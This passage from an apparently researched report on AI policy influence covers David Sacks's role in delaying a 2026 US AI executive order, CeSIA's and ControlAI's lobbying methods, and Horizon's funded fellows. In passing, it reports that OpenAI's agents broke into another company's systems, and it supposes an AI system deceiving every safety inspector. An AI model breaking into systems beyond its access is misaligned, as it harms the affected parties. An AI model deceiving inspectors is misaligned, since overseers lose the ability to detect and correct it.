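| Musk spoke to Trump before the cancellation | Unnamed sources of Axios | Musk denies it, on record |
| Zuckerberg spoke to Trump before the cancellation | Unnamed sources of Axios | Meta denies it, on record |
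| Trump postponed partly because several chief executives could not attend | Four unnamed people, cited by Cai and colleagues | Trump gave a different reason |

The evidence for Sacks's call is stronger than for the other two, since several news organisations reported it from their own sources and he did not publicly deny it at the time. But the officials who described it had just seen weeks of their work collapse and so had a motive to blame him.

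Companies could also have influenced Trump without calling him. Semafor's sources said Musk and others succeeded by appealing to officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office who wanted faster AI development. Their account is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement that he did not know the contents of the order.

An unnamed source told Axios that the order was "just something doomers wanted", meaning people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe. Twelve days later, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) wrongly attributed the remark to Sacks.

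### Sacks's position after March

Sacks gave up the title of czar in late March but kept his access. In the week of the planned signing, Cairncross, the president's science adviser Michael Kratsios and the White House staff secretary Will Scharf briefed him on the order. Sacks said he could live with it but wanted a shorter review period. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) calls him "White House AI advisor", while Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* calls him a "current adviser" with a "new perch outside the White House". He was evidently still advising the president, but these labels do not establish what formal post he held, if any.

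Under any of these descriptions, Sacks had no right to approve or block the order, since only Trump could sign it. The description matters more for judging his conduct. Warning the president about a bad policy is part of an official adviser's job, even if he annoys his colleagues by going around them, but it is lobbying when a private investor does it on behalf of an industry. Sacks seems to have been close to both roles.

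### How the drafts differ

After the signing, several news organisations emphasised that the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026), a notice on the legal site Lawfare, called the signed text "nearly identical" to a leaked draft. Both descriptions are correct and refer to the same draft, which Politico published on May 22. *Trump's unsigned AI executive order* (Cai, 2026) describes that draft as allowing reviews of up to 90 days.

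A line-by-line comparison of Gizmodo's copy of the draft with the order the White House signed, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, shows only one other substantive change. The draft required the agencies to consult the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), among other officials. The signed order names the Secretary of Commerce, acting through that director. The remaining differences are stylistic, such as "Federal Government" in place of "U.S. Government". In both versions, the review period runs until the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release that many news reports mention.

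Companies had asked for the period to be cut from 90 days to 14, and the cut to 30 gave them 60 of the 76 days they wanted removed. It is less clear that the telephone call caused this, because both the companies and Sacks had already asked for a shorter period. But officials had kept the 90 days in the text that Trump was due to sign, and the cancellation forced them to reconsider.

A source also told Axios that Sacks had secured a voluntary scheme when others wanted a mandatory one, and that he and Ryan Baasch, Hassett's deputy, had pushed for the clause against licensing. They may have done so, but they cannot have done it through the May 21 call, because the cancelled draft was already voluntary and included the clause. As early as May 8, Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) described a draft without compulsory approval. Tom's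 Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* mentions reports of an even earlier version that would have made the review mandatory. If those reports are accurate, the opponents of regulation won their largest concession during the drafting, when the participants were bound to secrecy and few journalists were watching.

### Why one call could be enough

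In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the drafters had real authority over the order as long as a busy president was ready to sign what they gave him. But Trump had several advisers who disagreed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the order is worth 1 to Trump if the drafters are right and −2 if Sacks is. If Trump is 80% confident in the drafters, the expected value of signing is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so he signs. If a call from Sacks lowers his confidence to 60%, the expected value is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so he does not sign, although he still thinks the drafters are probably right. Sacks therefore only had to raise enough doubt. Trump also lost little by postponing, since he could sign later.

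Sacks argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews would slow them down and help China, and that a voluntary scheme might become compulsory. He also warned that reviews could delay small updates to existing models and that a later administration could abuse the system. White House officials said that minor updates would not face delays and that the order would not bind future administrations anyway, but those who did not know about the Thursday call could not make these points during it.

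Trump also had reason to think Sacks shared his goals, since both men disliked regulation and worried about losing to China. An AI safety campaigner with the same access and equally good arguments would probably have had less effect.

### Whether Trump would have refused anyway

One source told Axios that Trump delayed the order mainly because he "just hates regulation". If so, Sacks gave him an excuse to do what he already wanted. Trump's remark about seeing the problems himself supports this account, though presidents rarely admit that someone talked them out of a decision.

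Trump had disliked regulation for years, so that alone cannot explain why he changed his plans that morning. But if he had not looked at the details until then, which is plausible for a busy president, his dislike of regulation might have led him to cancel the signing without a call from anyone. The absence of several chief executives is a weaker explanation. If Trump had mainly wanted a better photograph, he would probably have set a new date for the ceremony, but he signed in June without a ceremony.

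The order he signed is the best evidence against the simple version of this theory. A president who rejected any government role in testing would not have accepted the same scheme 12 days later with a shorter review period. His general attitude probably made him easy to persuade, and the call, or something else that morning, determined the timing. Sacks therefore probably had a large influence on the decision of May 21. He had much less influence on the final policy, at most delaying it by 12 days and shortening its review period by 60 days.

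### How the order came back

The order's supporters inside the White House did not give up. According to TechCentral.ie, one senior official told Politico that the order had been "delayed" rather than cancelled and that the voluntary version was still under consideration. According to the same Politico report, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy Emil Michael wanted tighter restrictions on models like Mythos, Sacks wanted a more hands-off approach, and Wiles and Bessent held positions in between.

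WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross with reviving the text. Officials worked on it over the weekend, and senior aides met at the White House on Monday, June 1, with Sacks joining by telephone. Trump approved the order that night because he felt enough companies supported a 30-day period. Aides finished the wording on Tuesday morning, and Trump signed it the same day.

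Wiles, Bessent and Cairncross could not sign an order either, but their offices let them keep returning to the subject by calling meetings, redrafting the text and asking companies what they would accept. Bessent also wanted a decision because he could not discuss a similar arrangement with China until the administration had settled its own policy. This time Sacks was in the discussion, so the others could answer his objections and give him part of what he wanted. He publicly praised the signed order.

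The companies were on both sides. OpenAI and Anthropic had indicated support for the voluntary scheme before the cancellation, and executives at several of the largest firms afterwards told officials that they could not put off an order forever. Reports that "the industry" stopped the order are therefore misleading. Officials who spoke to WIRED presented the signing as a victory for Wiles, while an Axios source stressed what Sacks had obtained, and each side had an obvious interest in its own version.

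### Bannon's letter and the polls

Outsiders had also pressed Trump to act. A few days before the planned signing, more than 60 of his supporters, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, published an open letter asking the government to test and approve powerful AI models before release. Humans First, a conservative group, organised the letter. On May 22 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, released a poll of Republican voters in which 79% wanted the government to test models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threatened national security.

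An advocacy group's poll deserves some caution, because answers can depend heavily on how the questions are worded. According to Kahn, other polls also show wide concern about AI among Americans, including a majority of Republicans. Concern about an issue doesn't always decide how people vote, though.

The letter did not prevent the cancellation, and the signed order was weaker than the draft, whereas the signatories had wanted something much stronger. They may have made it riskier for Trump to have no policy at all in an election year. There is little direct evidence of that, since WIRED's sources mention aides and company executives as the people who changed his mind. Bannon nevertheless welcomed the result. For the "first time it's on a piece of paper, a structure and a process", he said, as quoted in The Week's *Where does the Trump administration really stand on AI?*

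### The case against the order

Sacks accepted that models like Mythos were dangerous and that the country needed defences. He argued on his podcast in May that government approval before release was "solving a problem that didn't really exist", because Anthropic and others were already keeping such models from the public. This is a reasonable point about the companies at that time, but it is less reassuring about a future developer that is more careless or needs money more. Such a developer could also decline to join a voluntary scheme, however.

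The length of the review was a practical problem. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, support the order but concede that a company that takes part will release its models later than one that does not. They cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, who pointed out that companies had recently released six models in three months. If all six had qualified for a full 90-day review, the government would have been reviewing about six models at any time, compared with about two under a 30-day review. The shorter period is more manageable but leaves testers less time to find flaws and software makers less time to fix them.

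Critics also feared favouritism. The NSA would use tests hidden from the public to decide which models to cover, and officials would help choose which companies received early access. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who called the signed order a step in the right direction, warned that a government could "weaponize" this discretion against a company it was fighting. He had in mind Anthropic, which the Pentagon had declared a supply chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models.

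The clause against licensing only partly addresses the fear that a voluntary scheme will become compulsory. White House officials told Sacks that the order would not bind a later administration, but the clause would not bind one either. A government can also make a voluntary scheme hard to refuse without changing its text, for example by favouring participants when it awards contracts. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market research group, therefore wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". Senator Bernie Sanders had the opposite complaint, that a voluntary order "does almost nothing to protect Americans".

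### "Governance by phone call"

Frazier and Rozenshtein published their article on May 26, when the order still seemed dead. They were less troubled by the loss of this order than by the lack of a reliable process for settling disagreements about frontier AI. As they saw it, American policy depended on whoever had spoken to the president last. Without an order, the government would still gain access to models, but through back channels and on terms it set case by case. It had reportedly already stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos. If a serious attack came, the White House would have to improvise under pressure and would probably impose harsher rules than the ones the order's opponents had just defeated. Frazier and Rozenshtein concluded that only Congress could provide stability.

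The signing a week later weakens part of this argument. Sacks did not have a veto, and officials settled the disagreement, at least for a time. But they did so in another private meeting, and the president could reverse the result as easily as he had cancelled the first signing, whereas a law would be harder to reverse.

The phrase also makes the call sound more exceptional than it was. Companies had been negotiating over the text in confidence since April, so Sacks was one of many people with private access. The drafters objected mainly because he used his after they thought the discussion was over. CSIS takes the delay and the shorter review as confirmation that leading technology executives can hold up or approve White House policy. That claim is too strong if it means executives in general, since several of those with the most advanced models wanted Trump to sign.

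### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until August 1 to design the voluntary scheme. In CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, an official said that they had finished it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the White House had completed the framework in August and was still withholding it.

The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a "de facto" licensing system, much as Sacks had warned in May. Conner listed basic facts that outsiders could not establish, including which models the framework covers, who has access to it and whether a participating developer may still share a model with foreign governments. A technology industry source had raised the last question with Axios on the day of the cancelled signing. As long as the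 framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether companies are free to refuse a review, how long reviews take or whether reviews have made any model safer.

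## Advising officials in private and briefing lawmakers in numbers

David Sacks could telephone the president because he had worked for him. Most people who want to influence AI policy start without such access, and two European campaign groups have tried to gain it in different ways. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, mostly advises a few officials in private. ControlAI, a nonprofit with staff in London, briefs as many lawmakers as it can and asks them to support its campaign in public. Both groups fear that people could lose control of advanced AI and want governments to set firm limits on it. Most of the evidence about their results comes from the groups themselves or their allies.

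### Three kinds of meeting

In his July 2026 account, Charbel-Raphael estimates that 70% of CeSIA's work is invisible to outsiders. He began in public campaigning and at first found private work alien and slightly distasteful. He now distinguishes three ways to behave in a meeting with an official.

He calls the first one the bazooka. The visitor delivers prepared talking points about an urgent danger, whatever the official is working on. This sometimes works, but an unconvinced official may not agree to a second meeting. A campaigner can take that risk in a parliament with hundreds of members, but it is more dangerous in a government where perhaps three or four people matter and all know one another.

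A useful adviser listens, finds out what the official is struggling with that month and helps with it, even if the subject is far from the adviser's own main concern. The adviser might write a short note, introduce an expert, or point out that another official document already contains similar wording, so the official can propose a measure without political risk.

Weeks or months later, the official may call with a question closer to what the visitor cares about. By then the visitor has become a trusted adviser and can speak more frankly. Charbel-Raphael adds that an adviser who never explains the risks may become a sycophant.

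### The case for the executive branch in France

People regularly ask CeSIA whether it should brief French parliamentarians as ControlAI briefs British ones. Charbel-Raphael leans towards no. Much of the legislation that matters in France is in the EU's AI Act, which the European Parliament has already passed. The president's office sets the long-term direction, including what an international AI summit in France will cover. The prime minister's office and a few ministries decide what the French AI safety institute does and what France puts on the agenda when it leads the G7. He finds it easier to talk to the two or three people who matter in these offices than to persuade a whole parliament. But if he had three times the staff, he would assign a third of them to parliamentary work, because members can sign open letters, ask questions in committee and give officials political cover.

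He does not think the same is true of Britain, where prime ministers come from Parliament and members of the governing party can force ministers to act. International bodies are more like France in this respect, since the G7 and the OECD consist mainly of governments.

He acknowledges that this approach is vulnerable to elections, because access to an executive depends on who works there. France is due to elect a president in 2027, and Emmanuel Macron cannot stand for a third consecutive term, so many of the advisers CeSIA has got to know may soon leave.

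### UNESCO and the Hiroshima questionnaire

CeSIA's best-documented example of private influence concerns a UNESCO working group on "red lines", limits that nobody should cross in developing or using AI. According to Charbel-Raphael, the group's draft report covered how people might use AI but not the dangerous things an AI system might do itself, and it largely left out loss of control. CeSIA objected and drafted the missing section, which the working group added. UNESCO had not yet published the report when he wrote.

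His other example is the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a questionnaire for AI companies that the G7 started and the OECD secretariat oversees. The companies' answers are public. CeSIA worked on the questions and, by his account, made sure they covered whistleblower protection and the thresholds at which a model's risks would become unreasonable without safeguards. The questionnaire doesn't force companies to adopt thresholds, but a company without one has to admit it, answer vaguely or leave the question visibly blank.

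In both cases officials had already decided to write a document, and CeSIA affected what it covered. This is a modest form of agenda setting. Anyone can check that the passages are there once the texts are public, but it is harder to check who wrote them or whether someone else would have pointed out the same gaps.

### Lobbying as free labour

*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, a 2006 paper by the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff, describes a kind of lobbyist who resembles Charbel-Raphael's useful assistant. The paper tries to explain why lobbyists in Washington spend so much time with legislators who already agree with them, when lobbyists who mainly wanted to persuade legislators or buy votes would do better to work on the undecided. It argues that legislators care about more issues than they have time and staff to pursue. A lobbyist supplies research,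 political intelligence and drafting for free, so an ally can do more of what they already want to do. Hall and Deardorff compare this to a matching grant, because the help is useful only if the legislator also puts in some work.

Suppose an official has ten hours a week for AI and spends two of them on catastrophic risks. An outside group offers an hour of skilled work for every hour she spends on them. If she still spends two hours, the subject gets four hours of work. An official who spends no time on catastrophic risks would get no matching hours, so the group has little reason to visit him. The group could instead offer no help and persuade the first official to spend four of her own hours on the subject, which would also produce four hours of work. Someone who saw only the result could not tell whether the group had persuaded her to spend more time or helped with the work.

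The theory fits CeSIA's work on the Hiroshima questionnaire well, since the officials wanted good questions and CeSIA supplied some. It fits the UNESCO report less well, because the group had left out a subject and accepted it only after CeSIA pushed back. The theory also doesn't explain why an assistant would help with matters he cares little about. Charbel-Raphael does this to earn a hearing later, which is closer to an exchange of favours. Once he is a trusted adviser, he hopes to change the official's priorities, which is ordinary persuasion.

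Hall and Deardorff wrote about legislators, but their work implies a limit for any group whose influence depends on doing free work for officials. If officials accept help only with what they already want, the group can speed up or improve a policy but will rarely reverse one.

### The Direct Institutional Plan

ControlAI wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, which it defines as AI systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined. Under its *Direct Institutional Plan*, campaigners first design policies to prevent superintelligence. They then inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, ministers, civil servants and journalists, and ask each to take a position. The policies include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on precursor technologies such as automated AI research, as well as a licensing system for advanced AI.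 The group hopes that countries will adopt such rules one by one and then agree on a treaty. Anyone may follow the plan without joining ControlAI.

The plan follows from the argument in *The spectre haunting the AI safety community*, an essay by its originator, that politicians have done so little because most lawmakers have never heard of superintelligence or of the risk of human extinction. He believes that once they have, they need little persuading because they don't want to die. In his view, the main obstacles are lawmakers' limited attention and a shortage of clear information and concrete actions for each of them to take.

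He was also arguing against policy experts who had warned ControlAI that extinction was too far outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without seeming extreme, and that it should talk about current problems instead. In little more than a year, ControlAI briefed over 150 British lawmakers and 112 supported its campaign, which he took as proof that the experts were wrong.

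ControlAI's staff began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024 without knowing any of them. García Martínez, one of the group's policy advisers, describes the first months of this work in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. By mid-May 2025 she had briefed more than 70 lawmakers, usually with a colleague. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

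### The comparison with eight other campaigns

By May 5, 2026, 125 parliamentarians had signed ControlAI's statement. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*, by lgonza and a co-author, compares the campaign with eight others in Britain to judge whether this was a lot. They picked well-known and fairly successful campaigns that differed in size, method and subject, and estimated how many politicians each had recruited, how long it took and how many people worked on it.

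ControlAI's 125 signatures in 16 months come to about 94 a year, or about 31 for each of the roughly three staff who worked full time on British lawmakers. Among politicians who had not supported the cause before a meeting, a little under half signed afterward. ControlAI's British subscribers also sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but these produced only an estimated five to ten signatures, at most one per thousand emails.

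The table shows ControlAI and the six comparison campaigns that recruited members of Parliament. It omits the other two, which recruited local councillors and voters. The last two columns come from dividing the study's estimates.

| Campaign | Lawmakers recruited | Period | Per year | Per full-time parliamentary worker per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 | 16 months | 94 | 31 |
| Zero Hour (climate and nature bill) | 246 | 5.5 years | 45 | 22–45 |
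| People's Pledge (EU referendum) | 87 | 12 months | 87 | 17–29 |
| The Big Ask (climate law) | 412 | 3.5 years | 118 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (against net zero policies) | about 50 | 3 years | 17 | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 9 | 2–3 |
| Results UK (international development) | over 375 | 40 years | 9 | 1–2 |

ControlAI did well by these figures, especially for a group with no contacts and an unfamiliar subject. But the per-worker ranking is less certain than the figure of 31 makes it look, because nobody knows exactly how many people worked on the other campaigns. If Zero Hour had one full-time parliamentary worker instead of two, it was more efficient than ControlAI.

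The totals also cover different legislatures. ControlAI's includes 32 members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures, while Zero Hour's includes only members of the Commons and the Lords. Without those 32, ControlAI recruited about 70 a year, or 23 per worker. About 46 of its signatories sat in the Commons, or 35 a year, the same rate as Zero Hour, which recruited 192 members of the Commons in five and a half years. The People's Pledge recruited 87 in one year, but it had a wealthy chairman, a sympathetic press and Boris Johnson's signature within ten days.

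A young campaign also has an advantage in such a comparison because the politicians who are easiest to convince tend to sign first. Zero Hour's average includes years in which it had to approach more reluctant politicians.

The study points out that the commitments differed too. The 412 signatures for the Big Ask were on an Early Day Motion, a proposed motion that is almost never debated. mySociety's *New to TheyWorkForYou* likens these motions to a petition service inside Parliament. Signing a statement about human extinction probably exposes a politician to more ridicule. But the Big Ask led to the Climate Change Act of 2008, while ControlAI's work has not led to a law.

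Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a volunteer group that ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclosed all this and invited criticism. They conceded that some of the politicians might have reached the same views without a briefing, though they thought ControlAI was clearly the main cause of so many speaking out.

### What a signature is worth

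Signing ControlAI's statement has no legal effect and commits the signatory to very little policy. Signatories call superintelligent AI a danger to national and global security and ask the government to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". The statement does not mention a ban or a licensing system, so someone who wanted only mild rules could sign it.

A commenter on *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* tested how much the signatories cared. He counted 35 of the 650 members of the Commons among the 112 supporters at the time, and searched for what five of them had said about AI. One had given a speech on superintelligence. For the other four, he found either nothing or remarks about deepfakes and the climate effects of data centres. He also noted that 33 members had signed an Early Day Motion on chatbots in February 2026, and concluded that getting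 35 names for a statement critical of AI was not very hard. Five people are a small sample, and politicians often care about things they rarely post about, but the test is a fair challenge to treating signatures as results.

The originator replied that the essay had claimed only that the experts were wrong about what politicians could bear to hear. The signatures support this claim, but they are much weaker evidence for the essay's larger argument that more cautious groups have wasted money and talent.

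Another commenter distinguished "fake" actions, such as signing a vague statement, from "real" ones, such as passing a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. He argued that information may be enough to get a signature, but that a costly law requires people to accept the worldview behind it. The originator agreed that the laws did not exist yet. He wanted to lead politicians through a series of public actions, each harder and more important than the last.

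A signature can be a valuable start to such a series because it shows campaigners whom to approach next. Signatures are a better guide to what individual members think than votes in the Commons, which are subject to party discipline. Alex Sobel, a Labour member who supported ControlAI's campaign, drafted an amendment to a government cybersecurity bill with the group's input in March 2026. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, and 11 members from three parties co-sponsored it. In September he introduced a bill ControlAI had drafted to ban superintelligence, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

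This is an almost pure case of lobbying as subsidy. Sobel already wanted to act, and a member without a ministry has few staff to write a bill. ControlAI's method also looks more like CeSIA's here than it sounds in either group's rhetoric. ControlAI briefed hundreds of people, but its main legislative proposals in Britain went through one of them. Charbel-Raphael, who prefers to concentrate on a few officials, makes a similar point about California, crediting the senator Scott Wiener as particularly effective in passing SB 53.

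### What has changed in Britain

The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one about the risk of extinction from AI and one about a possible international moratorium on superintelligence. ControlAI claims credit for both. The commenter who had counted the signatures was unimpressed, because the Lords have little power and debate several subjects every working day. CeSIA's executive director replied in the same discussion that he did find the debates impressive.

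At least one member of the Lords did more than sign. Early in 2026, Hunt argued publicly in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research* that Britain should lead the way to an international pause, and named ControlAI among the organisations that had called for a prohibition.

Sobel introduced his bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which allows an ordinary member to make a short speech in favour of a new law. On September 11, more than 70 members of both houses asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support it and to use Britain's coming presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. The letter committed its signatories to much more than the original statement did, because it endorsed a ban. At least one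 of them, John McDonnell, had also signed the original statement and so moved on to the next step, as the plan intends.

The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The Commons is due to consider it again on November 13, but Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says it will probably not get much further, since bills from ordinary members rarely pass without the government's help. The same article reports that the government rejected an emergency "kill switch" for AI, which is close to what Sobel's amendment proposed. The government has also not introduced the AI law it promised. The campaign has therefore not yet achieved the one thing its original statement asked for.

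Burnham has nevertheless moved closer to the campaigners' position in one respect. *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that he told a parliamentary committee later in the year that AI was at a "tipping point" and that controlling it would be the main goal of Britain's G20 presidency. He hopes that G20 members will sign a "Manchester compact" on human control of AI in November 2027. In their letter, the campaigners had asked him to use the G20 in roughly this way, but to seek a ban.

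There are good explanations for Burnham's choice other than the letter. OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and a well-publicised resignation from Anthropic in September had alarmed politicians in several countries. Burnham cited as his authority the government's own AI Security Institute, whose staff believe that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They are insiders, since they work for the government they advise.

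### Companies and ministers

AI companies have mostly chosen to lobby ministers. From the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025, lgonza and a co-author counted at least 530 meetings between British ministers and the AI industry or its supporters. In the technology department, industry representatives outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1. ControlAI had about one meeting with a minister, and none in the technology department.

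This supports Charbel-Raphael's view that much of the influence lies with the executive, even in Britain. Companies with plenty of money could have briefed every member of Parliament, but they concentrated on ministers. The figures leave out much of the companies' activity, because members of Parliament do not have to disclose such meetings. But companies also see ministers about investments and government contracts, and neither a count of meetings nor a count of signatures shows what changed. It would therefore be inconsistent for ControlAI's allies to treat the 530 meetings as proof of influence while asking for patience about their own 125 signatures.

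### The argument over what to ask for

The two groups disagree about what is worth asking for. Charbel-Raphael thinks that campaigners who hold out for a moratorium neglect less demanding measures that could pass, such as compulsory incident reporting. ControlAI's Andrea Miotti responded to the AI executives who called for slower development in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, writing that slowing down "would do nothing" about the danger of extinction and that only a worldwide ban would reduce it.

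Part of this disagreement is technical. People who work inside institutions tend to believe in several imperfect layers of protection, such as tests, audits, incident reports and liability. If three layers each fail 20% of the time and their failures are unrelated, all three fail together only 0.8% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008), so each new layer that an adviser gets into an official document improves safety. But if one cause defeats all three layers, such as an AI system clever enough to deceive every inspector, they fail together 20% of the time, and the second and third layers add nothing. Many campaigners for a ban expect something closer to the second case. Charbel-Raphael thinks legal and political safeguards fail for different enough reasons to be worth adding, but he is less sure about the technical ones.

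Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI criticizes private advice more sharply. One of Charbel-Raphael's main measures of success is how often official documents adopt CeSIA's recommendations. Alfour objects that officials adopt wording they already found acceptable, so the count mainly shows that an adviser has learned to propose such wording.

Some invented numbers make the objection clearer. Suppose an adviser makes five safe recommendations and five bold ones. Officials would adopt each safe one with probability 0.8 without him and 0.9 with him, and each bold one with probability 0 without him and 0.1 with him. He can expect five adoptions, but only one of them is due to him. If he makes ten safe recommendations instead, he can expect nine adoptions, and still only one is due to him. His record has almost doubled while his effect has stayed the same, and he no longer has any chance of getting a bold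 proposal adopted.

Charbel-Raphael does not claim to have refuted this argument, but his two examples partly answer it, because a proposal can be acceptable to officials and still be missing from their draft until someone suggests it. He also accepts that public campaigning can affect what an official is willing to consider, even if the official never reads a particular article. CeSIA uses opinion polls this way. It commissioned one in which French respondents favoured red lines for AI by nine to one, so it can now tell a nervous adviser that supporting red lines is politically safe.

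The two sides also argue about honesty. ControlAI's originator thinks that a policy group whose staff fear extinction has a duty to tell officials so plainly, and that calling this unprofessional has been an excuse for avoiding it. Someone who assists officials for months before raising the subject would fall short of this standard. One commenter on his essay accused ControlAI of running a misleading campaign about deepfakes to slow AI down. The originator denied that it was misleading and said the commenter had never made a detailed case.

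ControlAI's supporters may be right that public commitments last longer than private access, but elections threaten both. The Conservative Environment Network's membership in the Commons fell from over 130 to 49 at the 2024 election. One party's defeat would hurt ControlAI less because its signatories come from several parties, and members of the Lords do not face elections.

### CeSIA's credit and the lack of criticism

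Charbel-Raphael began his account by asking readers whether they knew who was responsible for a long list of important decisions. He asked, for example, who negotiated the Seoul commitments and who ensured that nonprofits could take part in drafting the EU's Code of Practice. He added that CeSIA had been involved in some of these decisions.

A reader who works on AI in France doubted that CeSIA had caused the successes for which it claimed partial credit, and thought the effect of such work was very hard to measure. Charbel-Raphael replied that the list was meant to show that hidden work exists, and he edited the text to say that CeSIA "was not in the vast majority of those rooms". He limited his specific claims to a few results that he said people could check now or soon, including the Hiroshima questions and the UNESCO section.

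The reader accepted the correction but worried that private advice, unlike public work, may never be criticized, so advisers may not find out when it is bad. If only three or four people in a government matter and one group advises them poorly, that group can damage the reputation of every similar group without any of them learning why. The reader also worried that advisers who depend on an official's trust will avoid unwelcome subjects. He suggested that advisers explain their reasoning openly, so that trust would depend on whether they were right. Charbel-Raphael had already conceded the danger of sycophancy, and answered that CeSIA takes advice from people with political experience. This may help with bad manners and bad timing, but it offers little protection against advice that everyone involved wrongly believes is good.

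### What funders can see

Donors, like historians, have trouble detecting private influence, and they can reward only what they detect. Charbel-Raphael warns funders of a "legibility bias" that may leave hidden work underfunded. He thinks groups should publish only enough to earn a good reputation, since a private memo to the one official who can act on it may achieve more than a paper at a leading conference. He calls CeSIA's website a showcase that does not necessarily reflect the group's daily work.

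ControlAI can give donors figures on its work. *ControlAI's 2025 impact report* (Andrea, 2026) reports that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. From the comparison of British campaigns, lgonza and the co-author concluded that ControlAI was among the most cost-effective groups to fund for people worried about extinction. The comparison cannot support that conclusion, because it measures how fast a group collects names, and none of the eight other campaigns was about AI. It therefore can't help a donor judge whether ControlAI or CeSIA would do more.

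ControlAI has also found fundraising difficult, even though its results can be counted. *The spectre haunting the AI safety community* describes donors repeatedly asking why they should not support something less controversial. Both groups believe that funders are biased against them, CeSIA because its work is hard to see and ControlAI because its message is controversial. Neither has published figures on who received how much, so both complaints are plausible but untested.

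A funder could reduce the first problem by asking officials in confidence which outside advice they had used. But officials may be reluctant to admit that a campaign group wrote part of their text, and a group would naturally suggest that the funder interview the officials who liked it best.

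## Funded policy fellows and election spending

CeSIA and ControlAI try to persuade officials already in office. Donors can also fund the staff who advise those officials, or spend money to influence which politicians win elections. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, an American nonprofit, trains specialists in AI and other new technologies and pays them to work as fellows in congressional offices and federal agencies. In the 2026 midterm elections, two networks of political committees, one backed by OpenAI's president and the other partly by Anthropic, reported spending more than $115 million between them. Public records break down much of the election spending by contest, but they don't show what advice fellows give.

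### How Horizon pays and places its fellows

Remco Zwetsloot, who co-founded Horizon, had earlier recruited staff for a think tank at Georgetown University. In an interview for The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he recalled that hiring technical people with no policy experience was risky, and that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI. He started the fellowship to give technical people a way into policy work.

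Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the terms for the 2027 fellows. From January to March, they train part-time in how the federal government works and how to write memos. In April and May they decide which host organisations to approach, and Horizon helps with introductions, applications and interview practice. They then work full-time at the host for a year, with a possible second term. Horizon pays a base salary of $130,000, up from $105,000 in 2023, and at least $190,000 for senior fellows with long experience. Junior fellows are paid at a rate of $78,000 a year for a six-month term and can work only at think tanks.

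A fellow's host supervises and directs all of their work. Horizon takes no policy positions and says it gives fellows none to promote, but fellows may work on subjects its donors care about. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work temporarily in government. Conflict-of-interest law covers such staff in federal agencies, but it mainly concerns financial interests. A donor who wants strict AI rules because they fear a catastrophe may have no financial interest in those rules.

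Horizon expanded in 2026. Its AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk advertised that summer, places specialists in executive branch offices to work on AI security as soon as possible. Horizon also runs a part-time programme for people who want careers in AI policy. According to La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026), participants can request up to $100,000 each, including to support themselves in unpaid or underpaid policy jobs. The list of Horizon fellows may therefore omit other people whose policy work Horizon supports.

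### Who funds Horizon

Horizon's first $2.9 million came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation run by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Another of the couple's foundations, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Moskovitz has identified with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Many of its members fear a catastrophe from AI.

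Some of the later money is harder to trace to its original donors. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a compilation of tax filings, lists $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage donor-advised funds, in which a donor hands over money and later recommends who should receive it, and the filings don't name the donors.

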